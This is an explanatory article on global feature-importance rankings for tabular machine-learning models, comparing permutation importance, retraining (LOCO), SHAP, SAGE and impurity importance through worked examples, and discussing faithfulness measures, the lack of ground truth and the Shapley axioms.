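# Global feature-importance rankings in machine learning and how they are tested against model behaviour

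## What a global ranking claims, and what it can be checked against

A global feature-importance ranking orders the inputs of a trained machine-learning model from most to least important over a whole dataset. Analysts compute these rankings for models too complicated to read directly. They may want to know what a credit model depends on, whether sex or race ranks near the top, or which of a thousand genes to test in the laboratory.

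The usual setting is a table. Take the Adult dataset, one of the long-standing public benchmarks in *AGOP-IxG* (2026), a comparison of attribution methods on tabular data. Each row is a person from a US census. Most of the columns are *features*, such as age, education, occupation and weekly working hours, and one column records whether the person earned more than 50,000 dollars a year. Training fits a function $f$ to these rows. Given a new row $x$, the function returns a *prediction*, for instance a probability of 0.8 that this person is above the threshold. A *loss* $L$ puts a price on the prediction once the truth is known: under the common logarithmic loss, 0.8 costs about 0.22 if the person does earn more than 50,000 dollars and about 1.61 if not. The average loss over the population is the model's error, or *risk*:

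$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}[L(Y, f(X))]$$

Here $X$ stands for the features of a random person and $Y$ for that person's actual outcome.

### From one prediction to a whole dataset

A *local attribution* is a set of scores, one per feature, that explains a single prediction. For one 45-year-old manager, it might give occupation a large positive score and working hours a small negative one. *Relative Feature Importance* (König, Molnar and colleagues, 2020) describes global methods as assessing a feature's effect over the whole domain rather than at specific data points.

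A global ranking can hide how much a feature's importance varies between rows. If capital gains decide the prediction for one person in fifty and have no effect on the rest, an average over all rows can rank capital gains below a feature that slightly changes everyone's prediction. A ranking also omits how far apart the features' scores are. A linear model with weights 0.99 and 0.01 on two comparable features gives the same order as one with weights 0.99 and 0.98. Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, use pairs like these to criticise quality measures that compare only orderings, and find it absurd that such a measure cannot tell the two models apart. The criticism is fair for a measure of local explanations, but a global ranking claims only an order, so anyone who wants to know *how much* more the first feature matters has to go back to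 the scores.

Two sound procedures can also rank the same features differently. Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, trained a random forest (an average of many decision trees) to predict daily bike rentals from 12 features over 731 days. The model explained 90% of the variance on test data. They then ranked the features once by shuffling each column and once by retraining the model without it. Temperature and season were among the top six both times, but in different positions, because the two methods measure different things.

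### The model, the data and the causes

One difficulty is that a ranking is computed from a model, but its reader often wants to learn about the world. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) names these two aims in its title and gives a case for each.

Chen and colleagues first consider a person who has been refused a bank loan and needs to know about the bank's model, whatever its merits. They trained a linear model of default risk on loans from the LendingClub platform and ranked each applicant's features with two versions of Shapley-based attribution, a method from game theory. One version credits only features that the model uses, while the other also credits features correlated with them. When the researchers set the top features to their average values one at a time, the predicted risk fell much faster under the first ranking. Much of this result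 was guaranteed by the algebra, because in a linear model the first version scores a feature by multiplying its weight by the difference between the applicant's value and the average. That score is exactly how much the prediction falls when the feature is set to its average.

The second case is a search for genes that govern the response to a cancer drug, where the particular model doesn't matter. The researchers took real gene-expression data, simulated a drug response from 40 of 1,000 genes, and fitted a sparse linear model. This time, the version that spreads credit over correlated features recovered more of the 40. The same property produces an odd result elsewhere in the paper, where a linear model predicts death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, and body mass index receives credit even though it isn't an input. That is false as a description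 of the model but defensible as a description of which measurements go together with mortality.

A ranking can be checked against two possible right answers. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, distinguish the features responsible for the outcome in the process that generated the data from the features that influence the model's prediction. If a model relies on a spurious column, a correct explanation of the model includes that column.

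A global ranking is even further from showing what causes the outcome. Suppose education affects income only through occupation. Once the table has an occupation column, education adds nothing to the prediction, yet sending someone to university would still change that person's income. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) prove in *Null importance* that a feature's association with the outcome vanishes exactly when its causal effect does, provided that the feature's values were assigned at random, as they can be in an experiment but not in a census.

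### Three meanings of "important"

Raskutti and colleagues define each sense of importance by stating when a feature has no importance in that sense. Three of these senses matter most for rankings.

A feature can be important because it *changes the predictions*. Feature $j$ is unimportant in this sense if the model $f$ can be written as a function $g$ of the other features alone, so that $f(x) = g(x_{-j})$ for every input $x$, where $x_{-j}$ is the row without feature $j$. This definition depends only on $f$, so it applies even to a model whose predictions are all wrong.

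A high rank can also mean that the feature *lowers the error*. Formally, this is the lowest risk achievable without the feature minus the lowest risk achievable with it, $R^*_{-j} - R^*$. The difference depends on which models are allowed. If the outcome is the square of $x_1$ and a second column holds that square, the second column adds no information to $x_1$, but a linear model still needs it because no straight line in $x_1$ reproduces a parabola. Many practical methods use a weaker version of this comparison, in which they keep the trained model fixed, corrupt one column, and measure how much worse the model performs.

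Finally, the feature may *carry information about the outcome*, regardless of how any model uses it. It can be informative on its own, or it can add information to what the other columns contain, and neither implies the other. For example, if the outcome is 1 exactly when two fair coin flips differ, knowing one flip doesn't help predict the outcome, but knowing both determines it.

The three senses of importance differ when a table contains the same column twice and the model averages the copies. Changing either copy changes the predictions, but deleting either one and retraining does not reduce performance, and either copy alone contains all the information in the pair.

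Raskutti and colleagues built ten synthetic data-generating processes around such situations. Four are sorted below, with the true formula for the outcome used in place of the model.

| Feature | Changes predictions | Lowers the best achievable error | Informative by itself | Causes the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One half of a pair that matters only in combination | yes | yes | no | yes |
| A noisy stand-in for a column the formula uses | no | no | yes | no |
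| An early link in a causal chain whose last link is also a column | no | no | yes | yes |
| A visible trace of a hidden cause | yes | yes | yes | no |

A feature can be important in one sense and not in another. Ewald and colleagues give the example of a doctor with a panel of blood tests, who might ask which markers are associated with the disease or which test the clinic could drop without losing accuracy. They add that no single importance score can be used to answer more than one such question. The claim "age is the most important feature" is therefore incomplete until someone specifies the sense of importance.

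### Faithfulness and the removal of a feature

*Faithfulness* is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model does when its inputs change. It corresponds to the first of the two aims above, being true to the model. It also matters legally, because US lenders who refuse credit must state their principal reasons, and those reasons must reflect the actual basis of the decision (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026, *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*).

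A *perturbation* is a deliberate change to one or more input values, made to observe how the model responds. The most common kind is meant to imitate a feature's absence. A model trained on twelve columns needs twelve numbers, so the absent feature's cell can't be left blank and has to be filled with a *replacement value*. *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (2020) lists two popular options, the column's mean and the value a row receives when the whole column is shuffled. The replacement value is only one of the decisions to make. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) describes a large family of methods by three choices: how to remove a feature, which behaviour to watch (the prediction or the loss), and how to summarise the effects.

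There are two ways to draw a replacement value from other rows. *Marginal replacement* ignores the rest of the row, so a person with a doctorate and thirty years in one job may be given an age of 19. That row is an *off-distribution input*, a combination unlike any in the training data. *Conditional replacement* draws a value that is plausible given the rest of the row, such as an age from people with similar careers.

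A two-column example in Ewald and colleagues shows how much this choice matters. Let $x_2$ be an exact copy of $x_1$, let the outcome be unrelated to both, give all three a variance of 1, and let the model be $f(x) = x_1 - x_2$. On real rows the two terms cancel, so the prediction is always 0 and the expected squared error is 1. Replacing $x_1$ marginally breaks the cancellation and raises the error to 3, so $x_1$ gets an importance of 2. Replacing it conditionally leaves it unchanged, because the new value must also equal $x_2$, so the importance is 0. Such terms also occur in trained models. In a simulation by the same researchers, a linear model learned $0.36x_1 - 0.36x_2$ from two nearly identical columns unrelated to the outcome.

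The marginal answer is faithful to the function, since the formula contains $x_1$, while the conditional answer is faithful to how the function behaves on rows that exist. *shapr* (2025), which presents software for the conditional kind, objects to marginal replacement on the grounds that a model's output at combinations never seen in training has little practical relevance. König and colleagues grant that such inputs are unrealistic but argue that they expose more of the model's mechanism, which is highly desirable where safety is at stake. Both positions seem right for their own purpose. Someone who wants to know what the model would do with a corrupted or manipulated record, for example, has reason to examine rows that do not occur yet.

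Measures of faithfulness can disagree about which explanation is better, even when they use the same replacement value. Suppose a model gives a score of 0.8 to anyone with a degree or a managerial job, or both, and adds 0.2 for long working hours. A person with all three scores 1. One test, *sufficiency*, keeps a single feature and sets the other two to "no". The score drops to 0.8 with only the degree and to 0.2 with only the long hours, so the degree is the better one-feature explanation. Another test, *comprehensiveness*, removes one feature at a time. Removing the degree leaves the score at 1, because the job alone is enough for the 0.8, while removing the long hours lowers it to 0.8, so the long hours are the better explanation. Shanklin and colleagues prove that this kind of reversal is possible between any two of three common measures: these two and *infidelity*, the squared gap between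 the change in output that the importance scores predict and the change that occurs. They argue that the measures disagree because the general idea of accuracy leaves choices open, not because some of them measure a fixed target badly. They treat only local explanations, but in a dataset where most people resemble the person in this example, the same reversal would occur in a global ranking.

### The missing answer key

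A model's income predictions on the Adult table can be tested by hiding the income column and comparing the model's guesses with it, but the table has no column with the correct importance of age, and nobody could collect one. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, give this lack of a correct answer as the reason explanations are so hard to evaluate. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues compare the situation to clustering, where an algorithm sorts unlabelled items into groups that users can judge only by internal properties. The gap has affected research habits. Rawal and colleagues report that one in three of roughly 300 papers proposing new explanation methods offered only anecdotal evidence that the method worked.

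Full access to a model does not provide a correct importance ranking to check against. In $f(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}x_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}x_2$, if the two columns are copies, the importance of $x_1$ depends on how importance is defined. The coefficients of a linear model, which researchers often take as the right answer, depend on the units of the features. Recording age in months instead of years divides its coefficient by twelve but leaves every prediction the same.

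Without an answer key that lists the correct importances, every check needs a substitute. Some researchers prove mathematically what a method's score must equal under stated assumptions. Others keep the model fixed, perturb features in ranked order and record how fast the model's output or accuracy changes. In retraining tests, researchers remove a feature, refit the model and measure the new error. Known-answer tests use data or models built so that the correct importances are known. Resampling shows whether the order stays the same with a new sample, training run or random seed. User studies test whether people who see an explanation can predict what the model will do.

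These substitutes do not all measure faithfulness. Baer and colleagues showed 200 participants explanations of a simulated classifier that were built to be 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% correct. Participants predicted the classifier's decisions less accurately at 70% and 55% than at 100%, but the study found no conclusive difference between 100% and 85%. A ranking could therefore contain errors that would not be revealed by testing how accurately its readers predict the model's decisions.

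Other substitutes favour certain methods. Rawal and colleagues object that a check based on perturbation may favour explanations that rest on the same kind of perturbation. This objection applies to the loan experiment, where the explanation and the check both use average values. Data with known answers have a different weakness. Baer and colleagues point out that a model can reach high accuracy on such data without relying on the features that the data's designers intended, in which case the known answers describe the data but not the model.

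## How the main methods compute a global ranking

The choice of how to remove a feature, and of whether to watch the prediction or the loss, can reorder the features of even a very simple model. Suppose a table has three features that are independent of one another, each with a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1). The true outcome and the trained model are

$$y = 2x_1 + x_2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad f(x) = 2x_1 + x_2 + 1.5x_3$$

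The model has the right weights for $x_1$ and $x_2$, but it also depends on $x_3$, which is unrelated to the outcome. A model of rents could depend on door numbers in this way if the high-numbered flats in its training data happened to be expensive. The model is off by $1.5x_3$ on every row, so its risk under squared error is $1.5^2 = 2.25$. The scores below are exact population values, and estimates from a finite table would vary around them.

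### Shuffling a column

Leo Breiman introduced *permutation importance* in 2001 as part of the random forest. The general version works with any model:

1. Compute the model's average loss on rows kept out of training.
2. Shuffle the values of feature $j$ across the rows, leaving the outcome and the other columns in place.
3. Compute the average loss again with the same model.
4. Subtract the original loss from the new one. Repeat with several shuffles and average the results.

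If $X_j'$ is a value of feature $j$ from an unrelated row, the score is

$$\text{PI}_j = \mathbb{E}\big[L(Y, f(X_{-j}, X_j'))\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[L(Y, f(X))\big]$$

In the example, shuffling $x_1$ changes the model's error on a row from $-1.5x_3$ to $2(x_1 - x_1') - 1.5x_3$. The difference between two independent standard normal values has variance 2, so the new risk is $4 \times 2 + 2.25 = 10.25$, and the importance of $x_1$ is $10.25 - 2.25 = 8$. Shuffling $x_2$ raises the risk to $2 + 2.25 = 4.25$, so its importance is 2. Shuffling $x_3$ changes the error to $-1.5x_3'$, whose average square is still 2.25, so the importance of $x_3$ is 0.

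By the same algebra, a feature in this kind of model with true weight $b_j$ and model weight $w_j$ has permutation importance $2b_jw_j$. The score is zero when either weight is zero, so a zero score does not show that the model ignores the feature. The model uses $x_3$ heavily, but $x_3$ scores zero because shuffling it only replaces one value irrelevant to the target with another.

Scores can also be negative. If the outcome is $x$ and a model predicts $-x$, its risk is 4, and shuffling the column lowers the risk to 2. Lee, Sood and Craven (2018), in *Understanding Learned Models by Identifying Important Features at the Right Resolution*, treat a loss that falls after a perturbation as a sign of overfitting, meaning that the model has learned chance patterns in its training rows. Overfitting is also a reason to use held-out rows in the first step. In the rent model's training rows, door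 numbers happened to correlate with rents, so shuffling them there would raise the error and make them look useful.

Breiman's original version computes the score tree by tree. A random forest grows each tree on a random sample of the rows and tests it on the rows left out of that sample, called the *out-of-bag* rows. Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2008), in *Conditional variable importance for random forests*, give the score as the share of out-of-bag rows that a tree classifies correctly before the shuffle minus the share afterwards, averaged over all trees. A tree that never uses the feature contributes zero. Standard software also offers a scaled version, which divides the average by its standard error. Strobl and colleagues prefer the raw score for its statistical properties. The simulations in *The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor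 correlation* support this preference, because the scaled scores were biased even when no feature was related to the outcome.

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, extended the idea to any fixed model and called the measure *model reliance*. They define it as the risk after switching the values divided by the original risk, and note that a difference would also work. In the example, the ratios are about 4.6, 1.9 and 1. For a single model, the ratio and the difference always rank features in the same order because the original risk is the same for every feature.

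Their estimator replaces the random shuffle with every possible pairing of one row's value of the feature with another row's remaining data. This removes the randomness of shuffling but requires $n(n-1)$ predictions, or about 100 million for a table of 10,000 rows. A faster version splits the table in half and swaps the feature's values between the halves, which takes only one prediction per row. For a linear model, the all-pairs version can be computed in time proportional to the number of rows. The ordinary shuffle also takes little computation. Ten shuffles of each of 12 columns require 120 passes through the data, plus one for the original loss, and no retraining.

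An analyst can also perturb several columns together. Lee and colleagues did this for a model that predicts asthma attacks from health records, where thousands of diagnosis codes may each have a tiny effect. They arranged the codes in a hierarchy, tested each family of diagnoses first, and tested its members only if the family had a significant effect on the loss. There were 8,740 possible tests, counting both codes and groups.

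### Shuffling within similar rows

Ordinary shuffling is a form of marginal replacement. Strobl and colleagues proposed a conditional version for random forests that shuffles a feature only among rows that resemble one another in other respects. For each tree, the procedure is:

1. Measure the tree's accuracy on its out-of-bag rows.
2. Choose the features to hold roughly constant, and collect every cutpoint at which the tree splits on them. If the tree splits on age at 30 and 50 and on education at 12 years, these cutpoints divide the rows into six cells.
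3. Shuffle feature $j$ within each cell and measure the accuracy again.
4. Take the drop in accuracy, and average it over all trees.

The conditional score measures what a feature contributes beyond the information in the features held constant. In the three-feature example, the columns are independent, so the scores are again 8, 2 and 0. When columns are correlated, ordinary and conditional shuffling can give different results. In a forest that predicted peptide binding from 104 amino-acid properties, one property ranked eleventh under ordinary shuffling and seventh under conditional shuffling.

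Conditional permutation importance requires a choice of which features to hold constant. In their simulations, Strobl and colleagues chose those whose correlation with feature $j$ was at least 0.2. *Conditional permutation importance revisited* (Debeer and Strobl, 2020) made the threshold an explicit setting that shifts the score towards marginal or conditional importance. The setting is part of the definition of importance, so a published conditional ranking is incomplete without it.

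The grid takes little computation because the trees already contain the cutpoints. A model without trees needs another way to draw plausible values, usually a second model of how the features depend on one another, and errors in the second model affect the ranking.

### Training again without the feature

*Retraining importance*, also known as LOCO for "leave one covariate out", removes the column from the table and trains a new model $f_{-j}$ on the rest:

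$$\text{LOCO}_j = \mathbb{E}\big[L(Y, f_{-j}(X_{-j}))\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[L(Y, f(X))\big]$$

This method needs no replacement values, so it creates no off-distribution inputs. But it requires one training run per feature in addition to the original, or 1,001 runs for a table of 1,000 genes.

These scores depend on what the training procedure learns when it is rerun, as well as on the example's formulas for $y$ and $f$. Without $x_3$, a good procedure finds $2x_1 + x_2$, which has no error, so $x_3$ scores $0 - 2.25 = -2.25$. Without $x_1$, the new model might still wrongly use $x_3$ and be $x_2 + 1.5x_3$. Its risk would then be $4 + 2.25 = 6.25$, and $x_1$ would score $6.25 - 2.25 = 4$. By the same reasoning, $x_2$ would score 1.

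But the new training run might avoid the mistake. The best model without $x_2$ is $2x_1$, with a risk of 1, which gives $x_2$ a score of $1 - 2.25 = -1.25$. A useful feature then looks harmful because retraining without it also fixed an unrelated error. Fisher and colleagues point out that comparing two models does not measure how much either one relies on a feature. They call the difference in risk *algorithm reliance*, since both models come from the same training algorithm. It is useful for deciding whether to keep collecting a measurement, but not for auditing a model already in use.

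### Sharing out a prediction

Removing one feature at a time can miss a pair of features that stand in for each other. The *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley devised in the early 1950s to divide the winnings of a cooperative game, deals with this by considering every subset of players. In machine learning the players are features. A *value function* $v(S)$ gives the amount that a subset $S$ of the features achieves together, and feature $j$ receives its average contribution over all the orders in which the $d$ features could join:

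$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Here $D$ is the full set of features, and the fraction is the share of feature orderings in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $j$.

The model in the earlier example gives 0.8 for a degree, a managerial job or both, and adds 0.2 for long working hours. A person with all three scores 1. If a missing feature counts as "no", whichever of the degree and the job is added first contributes 0.8, and the other contributes nothing. Each comes first in half of the possible orders, so each receives 0.4. Long hours receive 0.2, which brings the total to the full score of 1.

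Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built SHAP, a widely used local attribution method, on the Shapley value. For a given row, $v(S)$ is the average prediction when the features in $S$ keep that row's values and the others vary. They proved that only the Shapley value meets a short list of requirements. For example, the scores must add up to the prediction, and a feature's score must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much to every subset. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the proof takes the value function as fixed. Marginal and conditional replacement give different value functions, each with its own uniquely "fair" scores, so the theorem doesn't determine which kind of replacement to use.

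In the three-feature example, the two kinds of replacement give the same SHAP values. Each unknown feature averages to zero, so learning the value of $x_1$ changes the average prediction by $2x_1$, whichever features are already known. The SHAP values are therefore $2x_1$, $x_2$ and $1.5x_3$. For the row $(1, -1, 2)$, the prediction is 4 and the SHAP values are 2, −1 and 3.

To turn these local attributions into a ranking, analysts usually take their *mean absolute* value over $m$ rows:

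$$I_j = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} |\phi_{ij}|$$

The average absolute value of a standard normal variable is $\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.798$. Multiplying it by the model's weights gives 1.60 for $x_1$, 0.80 for $x_2$ and 1.20 for $x_3$, so $x_3$ moves up to second place. The scores measure how far each feature typically moves the prediction away from its average. Goldwasser and Hooker (2024) note in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* that the calculation needs no outcome labels. A company can therefore compute the scores for this month's customers before their outcomes are known, but without those outcomes the scores cannot show whether the model is right to use a feature.

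Exact Shapley values take a lot of computation because the number of subsets doubles with every added feature. Twenty features have more than a million subsets, and each subset needs its own average over replacement values, for every row. The basic shortcut is to sample subsets at random. Lundberg and Lee's KernelSHAP is more efficient and estimates all the scores for a row together by fitting a weighted linear regression. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) also covers shortcuts that use the structure of particular models, such as linear models and neural networks. According to *φ-Table* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025), fast algorithms for tree models did much to make SHAP popular for tabular data.

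### Sharing out the model's performance

SAGE, the method that Ian Covert, Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee proposed in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, applies the Shapley formula to performance instead of to a single prediction. Let $f_S$ be the model's average prediction given only the features in $S$, and $f_\varnothing$ its average prediction over all rows. The value of $S$ is the amount by which knowing those features lowers the risk:

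$$v_f(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[L(Y, f_\varnothing)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[L(Y, f_S(X_S))\big]$$

With no features, the model in the example predicts 0 for everyone, and its risk is the average of $(2x_1 + x_2)^2$, which is $4 + 1 = 5$. Adding $x_1$ lowers the risk by 4 because it accounts for the $2x_1$ in the outcome, and adding $x_2$ lowers it by 1. Adding $x_3$ raises the risk by 2.25 because it puts the term $1.5x_3$ into the predictions when the outcome has no $x_3$ term. These changes are the same whatever order the features are added in, so the SAGE values are 4, 1 and −2.25. They add up to 2.75, the difference between the risk of 5 with no features and the risk of 2.25 with all of them.

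The SAGE score for $x_1$ is half its permutation score because SAGE averages $x_1$ out, whereas shuffling gives the model wrong values of $x_1$, which add error of their own. For this kind of model, SAGE equals $2b_jw_j - w_j^2$, which is permutation importance minus that extra error. The same subtraction changes the score for $x_3$ from 0 to −2.25, because averaging removes the noise that $x_3$ adds to the predictions and shuffling does not.

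The SAGE paper proves that, under squared error or logarithmic loss, a negative value for any feature means the model is not the best possible. The paper also uses SAGE to look for corrupted columns in data from a Portuguese bank's marketing campaign. Shifting the month column by one in a test set lowered its SAGE value well below its value on clean data. Converting call durations from minutes to other units also visibly changed that feature's value.

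The practical algorithm draws a row and a random order of the features, reveals the features to the model one at a time, fills the remaining cells with values from other rows, and records how much the loss falls at each step. Averaging over many draws gives the SAGE values. An analyst could get the same result by computing Shapley values of the loss for each row and averaging them, but in the developers' experiments this took between a hundred and ten thousand times as many model evaluations. The algorithm can stop automatically, for example once the largest standard deviation among the estimates falls below 1% of the range of the scores. To save effort, it fills the empty cells by marginal replacement, although the definition of $f_S$ specifies conditional replacement. The two are equivalent when the features are independent, as in the example.

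### Adding up the splits in a tree

Tree ensembles such as random forests offer a ranking that costs almost nothing. A decision tree grows by splitting its rows into groups with more uniform outcomes. For classification, a common measure of how mixed a group is, the *Gini impurity*, is 1 minus the sum of the squared class shares. A group of five high earners and five low earners has an impurity of 0.5. Splitting it into a group with four high earners and one low earner and another with the reverse leaves an impurity of 0.32 on each side, so the split earns a reduction of 0.18. *Impurity importance*, or Gini importance, adds up these reductions for each feature:

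$$\text{Imp}_j = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\;\sum_{k \in N_t(j)} \frac{n_k}{n}\,\Delta_k$$

Here $T$ is the number of trees, $N_t(j)$ is the set of splits on feature $j$ in tree $t$, $n_k/n$ is the share of rows that reach split $k$, and $\Delta_k$ is the reduction in impurity at that split. Training already computes these quantities, so the ranking needs no further predictions.

The score describes how the trees split their training rows, not how well they predict new ones. A split cannot increase the average impurity of the rows it divides, so no feature can have a negative score. If a forest had learned to split on the spurious door number, each of those splits would add to the door number's importance.

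The score is also biased towards features that offer many places to split. Strobl and colleagues attribute this partly to multiple testing, because a feature with more possible cutpoints has more chances to find one that looks good by luck. Suppose a dataset has four rows, two for high earners and two for low earners, and two columns of pure noise. One is a yes/no column with two of each value. It separates the classes perfectly with probability 1/3, which reduces impurity by 0.5, and otherwise gives no reduction, so its expected reduction is about 0.17. The other is a random identification number, different for each row, which offers three cutpoints. It also gives a reduction of 0.5 with probability 1/3, but in the remaining cases its best cut isolates one row and still gives about 0.17. Its expected reduction is about 0.28, so the identification number would tend to rank higher even though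 both columns are uninformative. This bias led Strobl and colleagues to set impurity importance aside and work with permutation importance.

### Second by influence, last by usefulness

The three-feature model is not a tree, so it has no impurity scores. Its other scores are below, where $b$ is a feature's true weight and $w$ is its weight in the model.

| Method | Formula | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ |
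|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation, ordinary or conditional | $2bw$ | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Retraining, if the new models keep the other weights | $2bw - w^2$ | 4 | 1 | −2.25 |
| Mean absolute SHAP | $0.80\,\lvert w\rvert$ | 1.60 | 0.80 | 1.20 |
| SAGE | $2bw - w^2$ | 4 | 1 | −2.25 |

Feature $x_3$ ranks second by its influence on the predictions and last by its contribution to their accuracy. The rankings differ because the formula for mean absolute SHAP does not include $b$, so the true relationship cannot affect the score. All the other formulas combine $b$ with $w$.

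As a more extreme case, suppose someone replaces the outcome column with random numbers after training, without retraining the model. The mean absolute SHAP scores are still 1.60, 0.80 and 1.20, because the model's predictions have not changed. Permutation importance falls to 0 for every feature. The SAGE values become −4, −1 and −2.25, which puts $x_1$ last, because it influences the predictions most and now adds the most error.

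If $x_3$ were an applicant's sex, a permutation score of 0 would badly mislead an auditor who wanted to know whether the model's decisions depend on it, while the SHAP ranking would be useful. An engineer trying to improve the model would learn more from the value of −2.25. A deletion test could also support either order, depending on whether it measures changes in the predictions or in the error.

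### What averaging removes

A global score combines thousands of local scores into a single number, and the method of averaging determines what information is lost. In a signed average, positive and negative values cancel. In the example, the SHAP values of $x_1$ are $2x_1$, which is positive for half of the rows and negative for the other half, so they average to 0. The same is true of $x_2$ and $x_3$, so a ranking by signed averages would tie all three features at zero. Some cancellation is unavoidable in any model, because the SHAP values for a row add up to its prediction minus the average prediction, and those differences average to zero over the dataset.

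Taking absolute values prevents the cancellation but discards the direction, so a model with a weight of −2 on $x_1$ would have the same score of 1.60. Some important features have no overall direction. Kim and colleagues prove this with a model that depends on the square of one feature and linearly on another. With independent standard normal features and $f(x) = (x_1^2 - 1) + x_2$, for example, $x_1$ has a mean absolute SHAP of about 0.97 and ranks above $x_2$, at 0.80. A straight line fitted to the predictions has a slope of zero in $x_1$, because both very low and very high values raise the prediction. Blood pressure could behave like $x_1$ in a model of mortality.

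Both kinds of average can hide differences between subgroups. For example, a feature $x$ might raise the prediction in one region and lower it in another. Let $s$, which marks the region, be +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of $x$, and let the model be $f = sx$. Knowing only $x$ or only $s$ leaves the average prediction at 0, so whichever feature is added second receives all the credit, and each ends up with a SHAP value of $sx/2$. The mean absolute SHAP value is 0.40 for both features. The model $0.5x + 0.4s$, in which $x$ has the same effect in both regions, also gives 0.40 for both. An analyst who saw only these global scores could not tell that the effect of $x$ reverses between regions in the first model.

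Loss-based scores are also averages, so they can hide rows where a feature makes the prediction worse. In the row $(1, -1, 2)$ of the three-feature example, the outcome is 1 but the prediction is 4. The Shapley values of the loss for that row are −4, 2 and −6, so $x_1$ counts as harmful there because it pushes the prediction up when $x_3$ has already pushed it too far. Yet its SAGE value, the average over all rows, is +4. To stop a few extreme rows from making a feature look important, Lee and colleagues test whether the *median* change in loss differs from zero. However, a feature vital to a small minority of rows can fail this test.

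Kim and colleagues propose a table that lists more than the mean absolute SHAP scores. They fit a linear model to the predictions, using the top-ranked features, and report each feature's coefficient, its uncertainty, and the share of the variation in the predictions that the linear fit reproduces. For $f = sx$, both coefficients and that share would be zero, a clear sign that no single direction describes the model. The table would still not show in which rows $x$ raises the prediction and in which it lowers it. To find out, the analyst has to compute the effects separately in each region, and so has to suspect beforehand that region matters.

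## What can be proved about a ranking

A proof can show that an importance score of a certain size always implies a certain behaviour of the model, or it can give a counterexample. Most of this work concerns Shapley-based scores, because people often defend them by citing the requirements, or *axioms*, that only the Shapley value meets.

### What the axioms guarantee

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, examine whether those axioms suit feature importance. Apart from the requirement that the scores add up to the total, they list three:

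- *Symmetry*: two features that add the same amount to every subset get the same score.
- *Dummy*: a feature that adds nothing to any subset scores zero.
- *Additivity*: if one value function is the sum of two others, its scores are the sums of theirs.

The symmetry axiom determines when two features tie, and the dummy axiom determines when a feature scores zero, but neither ranks one useful feature above another. Kumar and colleagues show this by dropping additivity and splitting the total equally among all non-dummy features, which still satisfies the other axioms. For the model $2x_1 + x_2 + 1.5x_3$ and the row $(1, -1, 2)$, this rule gives each feature 1.33, while the Shapley values are 2, −1 and 3. The order therefore comes from additivity, which a game-theory textbook they quote calls "mathematically convenient".

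Additivity works well for models that are themselves sums. When a model multiplies independent features with mean zero, every feature receives an equal share of the prediction, whatever its value. With $f = x_1x_2$ and the row $(3, 0.1)$, the prediction is 0.3 and each feature scores 0.15. The equal scores are a poor guide for that row, because raising $x_2$ by one unit adds 3 to the prediction, while raising $x_1$ by one unit adds only 0.1. The tie is less misleading in a global ranking, because two features with the same spread are interchangeable over the whole dataset.

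The axioms also apply to each row's signed scores, but mean absolute SHAP drops the signs. The feature has a global score of 0.80 in both the model $x$ and the model $-x$. Their sum always predicts 0, so the feature scores 0 there, although additivity requires 1.60. The global score therefore violates additivity, the one axiom that produced an order. SAGE satisfies all the axioms at the global level because it applies the Shapley formula once, to a value function for the whole dataset.

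### A model that always predicts zero

The earlier model $f = x_1 - x_2$, with two columns that are always equal, also separates the two versions of SHAP. If the columns are standard normal, the average predictions under each kind of replacement are:

| Known features | Marginal replacement | Conditional replacement |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1$ | $x_1$ | 0 |
| $x_2$ | $-x_2$ | 0 |
| both | 0 | 0 |

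Under marginal replacement, $x_1$ adds $x_1$ when it comes first and $0 - (-x_2) = x_2$ when it comes second. The columns are equal, so its SHAP value is $x_1$. Likewise, the SHAP value for $x_2$ is $-x_2$. The two values cancel within each row, but each feature has a mean absolute score of 0.80. Under conditional replacement, both features score 0. Both sets of scores satisfy the axioms.

The case for 0.80 is that a mistyped cell would change the prediction, and a ranking full of zeros would not show this. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* summarises an argument by Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum that using conditional scores confuses association with causation. They therefore recommend marginal replacement for almost all uses.

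The argument for 0 is that replacing the model with the constant 0 would not change the prediction for anyone in the data. Aas, Jullum and Løland, writing about risk management, objected that marginal replacement can give implausibly large scores to highly correlated features. Kumar and colleagues describe a table whose third column is the product of the first two. Replacing one of the three values independently of the others almost always breaks this rule, and the model has learned nothing about rows that break it.

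Calculating conditional replacement exactly requires a separate distribution for each of the $2^d$ subsets of features. Kumar and colleagues also show that adding a redundant column can change the scores of the other features. It can change their order too. Suppose $A$ and $B$ are independent standard normal features in the model $2A + 3B$. Their global scores are 1.60 and 2.39. If a column $C$ that copies $B$ is added, conditional SHAP splits the credit between $B$ and $C$, so each scores 1.20 and $A$ ranks first, although no prediction has changed. If $B$ were a sensitive attribute and $C$ a harmless-looking proxy, two auditors could reach different rankings because only one of them included $C$.

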